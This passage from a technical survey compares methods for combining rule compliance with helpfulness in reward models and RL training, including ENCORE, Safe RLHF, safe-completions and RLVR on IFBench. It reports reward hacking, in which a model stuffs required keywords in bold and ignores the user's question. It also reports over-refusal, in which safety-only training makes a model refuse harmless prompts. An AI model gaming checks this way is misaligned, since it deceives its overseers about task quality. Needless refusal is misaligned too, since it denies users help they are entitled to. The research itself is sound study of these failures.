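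The comparisons helped the attribute scores even more. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on HelpSteer2's ratings scored 66.0 on RewardBench. After 40,000 comparisons were added, the average of its attribute scores reached 79.9 on the same benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter joint model with a gating network matched the 90.4 that Zhang and colleagues report for ArmoRM on the main categories, using 20,000 rated answers where ArmoRM used 585,000. None of these tests measures compliance with a specific rule, but the results support using both ratings and comparisons when ratings are scarce.

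### ENCORE: less weight for rules with scattered ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, give each score a fixed weight without training a gating network. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rate answers from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding stereotypes. For each rule they calculated the entropy of the ratings:

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the share of answers that received rating z. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all the possible ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which answer people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on another. ENCORE therefore makes each rule's weight proportional to e^(−H/τ), with τ = 2 by default.

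Li, Chen and colleagues justify this with a theorem about the Bradley-Terry loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a rule's weight depends on how the rule's ratings differ between the two answers in each pair. If those differences are unrelated to which answer people chose, the positive and negative terms in the slope cancel, and a weight that starts near zero stays there. ENCORE therefore gives such rules little weight from the start.

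The theorem is about ratings that fail to predict preferences, but ratings can have high entropy and still predict them well. Suppose every pair has one compliant answer, rated 1, and one violation, rated 0, and people always choose the compliant one. Half the ratings are then 1 and half are 0, which is the highest possible entropy for a yes-or-no rule, yet the rule predicts every choice. Li, Chen and colleagues call entropy a proxy for informativeness. The correlations suggest that it is a good proxy for the safety rules they tested, but a bank would have to check this for its own rules.

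They evaluated the method on RewardBench's safety tasks. These include "Do Not Answer", which contains questions that a model should refuse, and "should respond", a set of harmless questions with alarming words.

| Reward model | Do Not Answer | Should respond | All safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry score | 80.8 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Ten scores, equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
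| Ten scores, gating network | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Ten scores, ENCORE weights | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

Entropy weighting got about 22 more of the 740 pairs right than equal weighting did, and about 17 of those 22 were in Do Not Answer. All four models started from a Skywork reward model, and a closely related version of it scores 92.7 on the same tasks without this extra training. So ENCORE improved the way the ten scores were combined but probably didn't improve on the model it started from. A test with another starting model is hard to interpret, because its five task scores imply an average of 87.3, but the table lists 83.1.

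### RAMO: the rules that separate two answers

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, choose rules separately for each pair of answers. Their reward model, RAMO, draws on a pool of 100 safety rules. A language model first rates both answers on all 100. They then pick the five rules on which the two ratings differ most, with some preference for rules whose wording resembles the prompt. Rating every new pair on all 100 rules would take a lot of compute, so they trained a smaller model on 63,000 pairs to predict the five rules directly.

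The answer with the higher average score on the five rules is labelled as the chosen one, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model learns from these labels. The rules affect only the labels, so RAMO still produces a single score. Li, Gao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, picking the rules on which the two answers differ most gives the most information about which answer is truly better. This makes sense when only a few rules can be used, since a rule that both answers follow equally well can't help to choose between them.

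Just 1,000 pairs were enough to improve a strong Skywork model:

| Labels for the extra training | Do Not Answer | Should respond | All safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 77.2 | 96.4 | 92.7 |
| Five random rules for each pair | 79.9 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| All 100 rules | 81.6 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| Five rules with the largest differences | 91.2 | 93.2 | 95.1 |

Using five well-chosen rules worked better than averaging all 100, but the model also became more likely to favour refusing a harmless question. The same trade-off appeared when Li, Gao and colleagues relabelled 5,000 pairs of human data. Compared with the human labels, their labels raised the overall safety score from 91.2 to 93.7 but lowered the score on harmless questions from 94.0 to 89.6. Training policies with RAMO raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on a safety test from 54.2 to 56.8, and a 3-billion-parameter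 model's from 76.7 to 77.4.

### Could a rare but important rule disappear?

ENCORE wouldn't discard a rule just because violations are rare. If 1% of answers break a yes-or-no rule, its entropy is 0.06, compared with 0.69 for a rule that half of them break. Because ENCORE favors lower entropy, the rule that is rarely broken would get about 38% more weight. The extended version of *ENCORE* (2025) suggests that constant ratings, the extreme case, may reflect a confident judgment that every answer complies.

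Rules that are hard to rate risk getting little weight. If a rule's ratings were spread evenly over ten values, its entropy would be 2.30, and it would get about a third of the weight of the rule that 1% of answers break. In ENCORE's data, a rule that answers should condemn violence had notably high entropy, possibly because many answers have nothing to do with violence and it is unclear how to rate them. The bank's APR rule could have the same problem with questions about opening hours, and its rule against promising approval has many borderline cases. A variant that keeps only the five lowest-entropy rules would drop such rules completely, though it still scored 87.3 on the safety tasks.

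Learned weights carry a different risk when violations are rare. Suppose that when only one of two answers follows a rule, labellers choose it 95% of the time. The best-fitting weight for that rule is 2.94 whether such pairs make up all of the training data or 1% of it. But at 1%, the initial gradient on the weight is only a hundredth as large, so the weight may still be far too small when training stops.

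RAMO is better at picking out the rule behind a rare violation, but it can still prefer the answer that breaks that rule. If one answer states the APR and the other doesn't, that rule has a difference close to 1 and is likely to be among the five. That rule counts for only a fifth of the average, though, so the answer without an APR wins by 1.2 to 1.0 if it is ahead by 0.3 on each of the other four rules. Neither method accounts for how serious a violation is, so the bank would have to set a minimum weight for some rules itself.

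### Scarce ratings and overlapping qualities

HelpSteer2 contains about 21,000 rated answers, while Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million comparisons. Language models can produce ratings much faster than people, but the quality of those ratings varies. Still, a small set of careful ratings is not always the better choice. Zhang and colleagues report that their 2-billion-parameter model scored 55.8 on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2 and 50.6 when trained on 240,000 ratings by GPT-4, but their 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.0 with the human ratings and 76.3 with GPT-4's.

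Separate ratings can also contain much the same information. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. This may be because wrong answers aren't helpful, but it leaves few examples that show a model the difference. So even with a separate rating for the APR, the bank's model could reward the repayment schedule instead if the two always appeared together.

A fixed set of scores can't cover a new rule. If the law required the bank to state the total cost of a loan, none of ArmoRM's 19 scores would measure whether an answer did so. Adding a score would take little computing because the main network is frozen, but someone would have to rate answers on the new rule and retrain the gating network. The frozen embedding also might not contain the information the new score needs. Criteria written for each prompt don't require a new score, but they do require a grader that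 can apply them.

### The weighted sum still allows trade-offs

ArmoRM and ENCORE finish by combining their separate scores into one total, so enough clarity can again make up for a missing APR, as in OpenAI's sum. A developer could see that such an answer has an APR score of zero, but the policy trains only on the total.

If scores range from 0 to 1, a rule's weight must be greater than the combined weight of all the graded qualities, or high scores on those qualities can make up for breaking the rule. With 20 equally weighted rules, that leaves less than 1/21 of the total weight, or 4.8%, for the graded qualities. A developer could set such weights by hand, but nothing in ArmoRM's training makes the gating network learn them.

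## Llama 2, Safe RLHF and safe-completions: rules as gates and limits

A weighted sum of helpfulness and safety scores lets a high enough helpfulness score make up for a broken rule. Since 2023, researchers have combined the two scores in three other ways to train language models. For Llama 2, Meta ignored the helpfulness score whenever the safety score was too low. Safe RLHF, from Peking University, limits the average harmfulness of a model's answers and raises the penalty for harm until the model meets the limit. OpenAI's safe-completions multiply helpfulness by safety.

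All three are safety methods, but their formulas work equally well for the bank's APR rule. Suppose a customer asks about a car loan, and two answers get these scores between 0 and 1:

| Answer | Compliance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A: plain, states the APR | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| B: clear and detailed, omits the APR | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The bank wants A to get the higher reward.

### Llama 2's threshold

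For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons from labellers, who judged helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each. Meta then trained one reward model mainly for helpfulness and another mainly for safety. Each did better on its own kind of data, but the difference was small for safety. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with labellers 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On pairs where labellers had called one answer significantly better, the figures were 94.3% and 89.9%.

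With R_s for the safety score and R_h for the helpfulness score, the combined reward is

R = R_s if the prompt has a safety flag or R_s < 0.15

R = R_h otherwise

Meta flagged prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. It then applied the inverse of the logistic function to R and rescaled the results, which changes the distances between scores but not their order.

If the car-loan question has no flag, A passes the threshold and gets its helpfulness score, 0.5, while B fails and gets its compliance score, 0.05. Making B more helpful would not change that score, so helpfulness can no longer make up for the missing APR.

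However, the gate doesn't quite put every violation below every compliant answer. A very poor answer that states the APR might score 0.03 for helpfulness, below B's score of 0.05. For flagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count. If the bank flagged every loan question, an answer that gave only the APR could beat A just by being slightly easier to recognise as compliant.

The threshold also makes the reward change abruptly. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. After the inverse logistic function, the reward drops from 2.20 to −1.82 because of a difference that could easily be noise in the safety model. Above the threshold, a higher safety score doesn't increase the reward, so the reward doesn't train the policy to move from 0.16 to 0.95.

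In Meta's test data, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. The other 45% would receive their full helpfulness score if the prompt wasn't flagged. Raising the threshold would catch more of them, but would probably also penalise more safe answers.

### A newer gate with fixed penalties

The Qwen team used a different gate in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3Guard is a classifier that labels answers as safe, unsafe or controversial and also detects refusals. The team used it with a separate helpfulness model to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model:

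reward = min(−10, helpfulness) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe

reward = min(−5, helpfulness) if the answer is a refusal

reward = helpfulness otherwise

An unsafe answer scores at most −10, and a refusal at most −5. As long as the helpfulness model scores every answer above −5, including refusals and violations, a safe refusal gets exactly −5 and a violation exactly −10. Other safe answers then rank above safe refusals, which rank above violations. This is close to the bonus M for complying, with an extra level for refusals.

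The team compared this with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for anything else. Two other models judged safety, so that the policy couldn't score well just by exploiting Qwen3Guard's mistakes. These are the results without step-by-step reasoning:

| Training | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusals | Chat benchmark win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
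| Safety reward only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Gated reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model trained only on safety must have refused at least 134 of the harmless prompts. The gated reward removed the incentive to refuse harmless prompts and made the model slightly better at ordinary chat. However, the two judges gave different results for its safety. Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% of its answers as unsafe, about seven times as many as WildGuard did.

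### A cost model with a zero point

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, also separated helpfulness from safety, but their annotators labelled each answer safe or unsafe before comparing answers. They checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

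The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels together train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers a higher cost C. If y_w is the more harmful of two answers, the loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two costs. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

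Suppose the bank uses this method with the labels "violation" and "compliant", and its cost model assigns 4.0 to an answer without an APR and 2.5 to a compliant one. The comparison term is 0.20. The label term is 0.02 for the violation and 2.58 for the compliant answer, whose cost should be negative. Subtracting 3.25 from both costs gives 0.75 and −0.75. The comparison term stays at 0.20, so comparisons alone could not distinguish the two sets of costs. The label terms, however, fall to 0.39 each, which reduces the total loss from 2.80 to 0.98.

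Dai and colleagues point out that this is still a Bradley-Terry model. Each label acts as a comparison with an imaginary answer of cost zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The chance that a given answer is more harmful than the imaginary one is σ(C − 0), or σ(C). The labels would also help with the earlier home-loan question, where both answers omitted the APR but one still scored 6.0. Labelling both as violations would push both costs above zero, whichever answer the labeller preferred.

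### How the penalty rises and falls

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) relaxes the strict version for the same reason, since it would apply to every possible response. Leaving out the KL penalty, and writing E for the average over prompts and the policy's answers, the problem is

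maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b

where R is the helpfulness reward and b is the limit. The standard way to solve it is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

L = E[R] − λ(E[C] − b), with λ ≥ 0

To see why this works, suppose an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, E[C] − b is positive, and the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy stays below the limit, the opponent's best choice is to set λ to zero, which leaves E[R]. A policy that maximises L against this opponent therefore has the highest average reward among policies that meet the limit.

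Training alternates between the two sides. While λ is fixed, the policy learns to maximise the average of R − λC, which is a weighted sum. The algorithm then adjusts λ according to how far the average cost is from the limit:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (E[C] − b)

α sets the step size. The extra factor of λ appears because the update is applied to ln λ, which also keeps λ positive. If λ starts at 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost stays 2 above the limit, λ reaches 1.08 after one update, 1.62 after five and 3.96 after ten. Once the average cost falls below the limit, the bracket becomes negative and λ shrinks.

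In the bank's example, the cost can be the log odds of a violation, which is −2.94 for A and 2.94 for B. At λ = 0.05, A gets 0.5 + 0.05 × 2.94 = 0.65 and B gets 0.75, so the policy learns to omit the APR. If this pushes the average cost above the limit, λ rises. At λ = 0.1, A gets 0.79 and B gets 0.61.

With OpenAI's rule-based rewards, the weight on a rule is fixed, so a policy could find an answer helpful enough to outweigh it. Under a constraint, the developer sets a limit on the average cost and training adjusts the weight, raising it if such answers become common enough to break the limit.

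### Results over three rounds

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, and repeated the process three times. Each round used new answers and labels and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set.

| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | Cost model's accuracy on safe/unsafe labels |
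|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 85.9% |

On the evaluation prompts, people labelled 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

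These gains include the effects of three rounds of new data, so a better test of the multiplier is the comparison with R − νC, where the weight ν was fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. As judged by GPT-4, the highest and lowest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF.

This result is a little surprising, because once λ settles, Safe RLHF maximises the same kind of weighted sum. In theory, fixing the weight at the final λ from the start would give the same best policy. The advantage may come from changing the weight during training, or from finding a value that the seven fixed weights missed. Both would be useful to a developer, but the final policy would be no stricter than one trained on a well-chosen weighted sum.

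Combining rankings with labels also seems to matter. When Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, the model's harmlessness improved much less. One plausible reason is that rankings also show which of two harmful answers is worse, so training can favor a less harmful answer even when it is not yet safe.

### What a limit on the average lets through

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the main weakness of this method "safety compensation". Suppose a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The second answer is unsafe, but the average cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero because the first answer's low cost offsets the second's.

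Lowering the limit helps, but it doesn't set a maximum rate of violations. If every compliant answer had a cost of −5 and every violation had a cost of 5, a limit of −3 would allow 20% of answers to break the rule. If compliant answers had a cost of −10 instead, the same limit would allow 47%. A model could even meet the limit by making its safe answers more cautious, without changing its violations.

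Their remedy, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). Safe answers then have a cost of zero, however safe they are, so they can't offset the unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues prove that the resulting problem is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the ordinary limit did not make the model safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

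The equivalence depends on a multiplier that can grow without bound. The average of max(C, 0) is never negative, so with a limit of zero the usual update can raise λ but never lower it. A language model gives nearly every answer some probability, so it can't meet the strict limit, and λ would keep growing. In practice, training stops at some finite penalty, and an answer that breaks the rule can still be helpful enough to outweigh that penalty.

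The bank could use a simpler cost of 1 for a violation and 0 for a compliant answer. The average cost would then be the violation rate, so a limit of 0.01 would allow at most 1% of answers to break the rule. The multiplier would replace M, the bonus for complying. All the violations could still be in answers to one group of customers, such as people asking about home loans, unless the bank set a separate limit for each group.

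Later methods change the constraint or how the model meets it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's weights. It also describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. The original formulation remains in use, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard constrained objective.

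*SPA* (2025) aims for a lexicographic order, with harmlessness first and helpfulness second. Optimising harmlessness completely before helpfulness isn't feasible for a language model, so SPA builds preference pairs that reflect the priority and trains the policy on them directly. This approximates the order but can't guarantee that the policy follows it.

### OpenAI's multiplied reward

Yuan and colleagues developed safe-completions because training a model to either comply or refuse works badly when the user's intent is unclear. A question about igniting fireworks could come from someone running a public display or from someone building a bomb. A model trained this way can only answer or refuse, so it risks giving dangerous details to the bomb-maker or withholding harmless information from the display operator. Safe-completion training evaluates the answer instead of the user's intent, so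 the model can give general information and leave out the dangerous details.

Two reward models score each answer between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it refuses with a clear explanation and useful alternatives. The final reward is

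reward = h · s

A's reward is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and B's is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If B's safety score s were zero, its reward would be zero however helpful it was, because each extra unit of helpfulness raises the reward by s. If the two scores were added instead, extra helpfulness would raise the reward by the same amount for a violation as for a compliant answer.

Helpfulness can still compensate for partial violations. An answer with s = 0.6 and h = 0.9 gets 0.54, more than a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness of 0.5. The product limits this because an answer's reward can't exceed its safety score, so no answer with s = 0.6 can beat a fully compliant answer whose helpfulness is above 0.6. Partial credit makes sense for safety, where some violations are much less serious than others. For the bank, a partial APR is useless, so its compliance score should be 0 or 1 unless the grader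 is unsure.

Yuan and colleagues call the two parts of the method a "safety constraint" and "helpfulness maximization", but the method has no limit or multiplier like those in Safe RLHF. The reward is calculated separately for each answer and doesn't depend on how often the policy breaks the rules.

### Where the product goes flat

If every sampled answer has a safety score of zero, every reward is zero. An algorithm like GRPO, which compares answers within a group, then has nothing to learn from, even if one answer is much closer to compliance than the others. Graded safety scores help, but only for violations mild enough to score above zero. The Qwen team's gate has a similar problem, since unsafe answers usually get the same reward, −10. The team dropped prompts whose eight sampled answers were all safe or all unsafe.

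Multiplying the two scores also gives zero to a safe answer with no helpfulness, so it can't rank a useless refusal above a severe violation. This is one reason it matters that OpenAI's helpfulness model gives credit for a good refusal. Multiplication also makes the reward for fixing a violation depend on how helpful the rest of the answer is. Adding the APR can raise the reward by up to 0.9 if the answer's helpfulness is 0.9, but by at most 0.1 if its helpfulness is 0.1.

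### Safe-completions against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained to comply or refuse with an otherwise identical model trained to give safe-completions. They also compared o3, a refusal-trained model, with GPT-5 Thinking, though these two differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completions made answers to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Among answers that the grader considered safe, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mainly because the model offered safe alternatives instead of only refusing. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

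People also compared answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Chosen as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining violations were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A reward that penalises severe violations more than minor ones should have this effect, but other differences between the two models may have contributed.

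Even the controlled comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from multiplying the two scores. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers, which showed it when to answer fully, when to give only general guidance and when to refuse. Yuan and colleagues also don't report a version that adds the scores instead.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more mixed results for the faster model, gpt-5-main. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main did significantly better on requests for illicit advice, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual-content violations to be of low severity.

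OpenAI's later documents don't report a change to the formula. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still has a section on safe completions, which uses the safe completion rate as its main measure but doesn't describe the reward. The *Safety overview* (2026) mentions improvements to grading during reinforcement learning without explaining them. Refusals also remain part of the training. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

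### Sum, gate, product and constraint compared

All the formulas can rank A above B when the grader detects the missing APR, but their differences are clearer when its score is uncertain. Suppose B includes "rates from 6%", and the grader scores its compliance at 0.6 instead of 0.05. The sum here weights compliance and helpfulness equally.

| Formula | A | B, violation recognised | B, violation mostly missed |
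|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.45 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2's gate, no flag | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2's gate, flagged prompt | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Constraint, λ = 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Constraint, λ = 1 | 3.44 | −2.04 | 1.31 |
| Product | 0.475 | 0.045 | 0.540 |

The unflagged gate gives B the largest advantage over A when the grader mostly misses the violation, because B then keeps its full helpfulness score. A still scores higher under the flagged gate, but only because that formula ignores helpfulness. A also scores higher under the constraint when λ = 1, because the cost keeps falling as an answer becomes more clearly compliant. That can encourage needless caution, and it also lets very safe answers offset violations in the average.

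A gate or a product determines how two answers rank, but not how often the trained policy breaks the rule. If A and a recognised B start out equally likely, the product's gap of 0.43 between them would lead the optimal policy to choose B 1.3% of the time with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, and 39% of the time with β = 1. Meta used a β of 0.01 or 0.005, so in theory its optimal policy would almost never choose an answer that scored clearly lower. A constraint with a 0-or-1 cost uses the violation rate measured during training to adjust the penalty for violations, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer complies.

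The bank could combine a gate, which would stop a recognised violation from earning credit for helpfulness, with a constraint, which would increase the penalty if too many violations remained. Both would still depend on the compliance score. If the bank's grader detected only 55% of violations, as Llama 2's threshold did on Meta's test data, a measured rate of 1% would mean a real rate of about 1.8%, ignoring false alarms. Training could widen the gap between the measured and real rates, because the policy loses reward only for violations the grader detects.

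## Tülu 3 and its successors: rules checked by a program

Ordinary code can check some rules without a trained grader. For "use at most 100 words", a function counts the words and returns 1 or 0. For "answer in valid JSON" (a data format with strict syntax), a parser returns 0 if it can't read the answer. Training on these results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Nobody has to compare answers for this part of the reward, and a pass means the same thing for every prompt, so the preference score's missing zero point is no longer a problem.

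The rest of the training works as before. If 4 of 16 answers to a prompt pass, GRPO gives each passing answer an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer an advantage of −0.58.

### Tülu 3's small last stage

In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert recalls that the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) came from the team behind Tülu 3, an open language model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024. He describes training the model in three stages: it imitated example answers, learned from preferences, and then went through RLVR on only about 10,000 prompts to strengthen core skills such as mathematics. That last stage is now seen as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

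The last stage of Tülu 3's training improved instruction following only slightly. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 81.1 before that stage and 82.4 after it on IFEval, the usual test. IFEval has about 540 instructions with 25 types of checkable constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

Ai2 has since released Olmo 3, in November 2025. *OlmoRL / GRPO*, a summary of its methods, describes reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, using both program checks and scores from a language model judge.

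### How well compliance generalises

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraints. They wrote 58 new constraints for a benchmark, IFBench, and 29 others for training, each with a Python function to check it. One IFBench constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. The benchmark adds its constraints to 300 prompts from real users. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

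They then used GRPO to train models on the 29 new constraints and IFEval's 25. Training for the model in the last row of this table started from the version of Tülu 3 in the second row. AlpacaEval is a general chat benchmark judged by a language model, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after imitation | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
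| Tülu 3 after preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| Trained only on program-checked constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

Compliance generalised only partly, as the model improved by 19 points on constraints it had never seen but still failed more than half the time. Attaching up to five or six constraints to a training prompt worked better than stopping at three, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. The range of numbers used in the constraints also mattered. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well or better.

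A bank that wants to enforce its own word limit is closer to the IFEval case, since it knows the rule in advance and can train a model on it. The model needs the harder generalisation to unfamiliar rules only for limits that customers invent.

Pyatkin and colleagues also used the checking functions to build about 32,000 comparisons between an answer that met every constraint and one that didn't. They trained on these with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. The preference-trained Tülu 3 scored 79.7 on IFEval after further training with DPO, and 89.7 after training with GRPO on the same prompts and checks. On IFBench the difference was much smaller, 29.3 against 30.6. The DPO pairs came from other models' answers, whereas GRPO learned from the policy's own, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training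 on comparisons rather than pass/fail results. It still suggests that a developer who has a reliable check should use it directly as the reward.

IFBench scores have risen a lot since then. Data Phoenix reports that Ai2 gained more than 20 points with Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, by continuing Olmo 3's reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs. xAI's Grok 4.3, at its medium setting, now has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. Grok 4.3 still fails about one time in six on rules that a short program can check.

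### Rewarding compliance alone

Compliance improved, but general quality declined. The AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, undoing more than half of the gain from preference training, while the mathematics score barely changed. Pyatkin and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to rate answers against the prompts with the constraints removed, and it rated answers from before the training higher than those from after it.

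In one of their examples, the model was asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response also had to contain at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections. The model kept repeating the required words in bold and never addressed the pricing problem, which none of the checks tested.

This is reward hacking, even though each check was correct. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) proposes a further check on whether the answer serves the user's intent, along with trap instructions that reveal when a model exploits shortcuts.

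### Adding a preference score

Pyatkin and colleagues' own remedy was to bring back a reward model. With V for the reward from the program checks and S for the preference score, the combined reward is

V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

V if V ≤ 0

They chose 7 because it was roughly the reward model's average score. With a single constraint worth 1 point, a good compliant answer gets 2, a poor compliant one gets 0.5 and a violation gets 0, so any compliant answer scores higher than a violation. With several constraints, an answer that meets more of them can score lower. One that meets two and reads badly gets 1.5, while one that meets only one and reads well gets 2.

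The resulting model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to the original 33.5, and 86.1 on IFEval. But it scored only 30 on IFBench, so most of the gain on unseen constraints disappeared. Its training used fewer samples per prompt than the usual setup, which may explain some of the loss.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a more general system called RewardAgent. A language model reads the instruction and decides which checks to run. To test whether an answer follows instructions, it extracts the checkable constraints, writes a Python script for each and runs the scripts. Another component checks facts. The reward is a sum:

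reward = λ · preference score + Σ w_i · check_i

All the weights are 1.0, and the score for instructions is the share of constraints met. The preference score comes from ArmoRM, which typically gives better and worse answers such similar scores that the 0.2 lost by breaking one of five constraints outweighs the difference. With a Skywork reward model, whose scores are much further apart, the same weights would make the checks almost irrelevant.

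On 444 pairs where only one answer met every constraint, ArmoRM alone picked the right one 62.9% of the time and RewardAgent 75.5%. This test is called IFBench, but it evaluates reward models and is unrelated to Ai2's benchmark of the same name. When a language model, rather than scripts, scored the answers, accuracy fell to 60.4%, so most of the benefit came from running code. Peng and colleagues also used a version of RewardAgent built on smaller open models to label a policy's own answers for DPO. The trained policy scored 58.2 on IFEval, compared with 52.7 when ArmoRM supplied the labels.

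### Code for some rules, a grader for the others

*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, leaves out the preference score. Code checks length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judges everything else, such as style and content. Each check returns 1 if the answer meets all the constraints it covers and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two. An answer that breaks only the word limit therefore gets 0.5, the same as one that fails only on style.

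They trained the imitation-only version of Tülu 3 on 22,000 instructions averaging 6.2 constraints each. CFBench, the second test in the table, covers a broader range of constraints than IFEval.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68.4 | 63 |
| Code only, for checkable constraints | 74.7 | 59 |
| Grader only, for the other constraints | 76.2 | 73 |
| Grader for all constraints | 81.7 | 70 |
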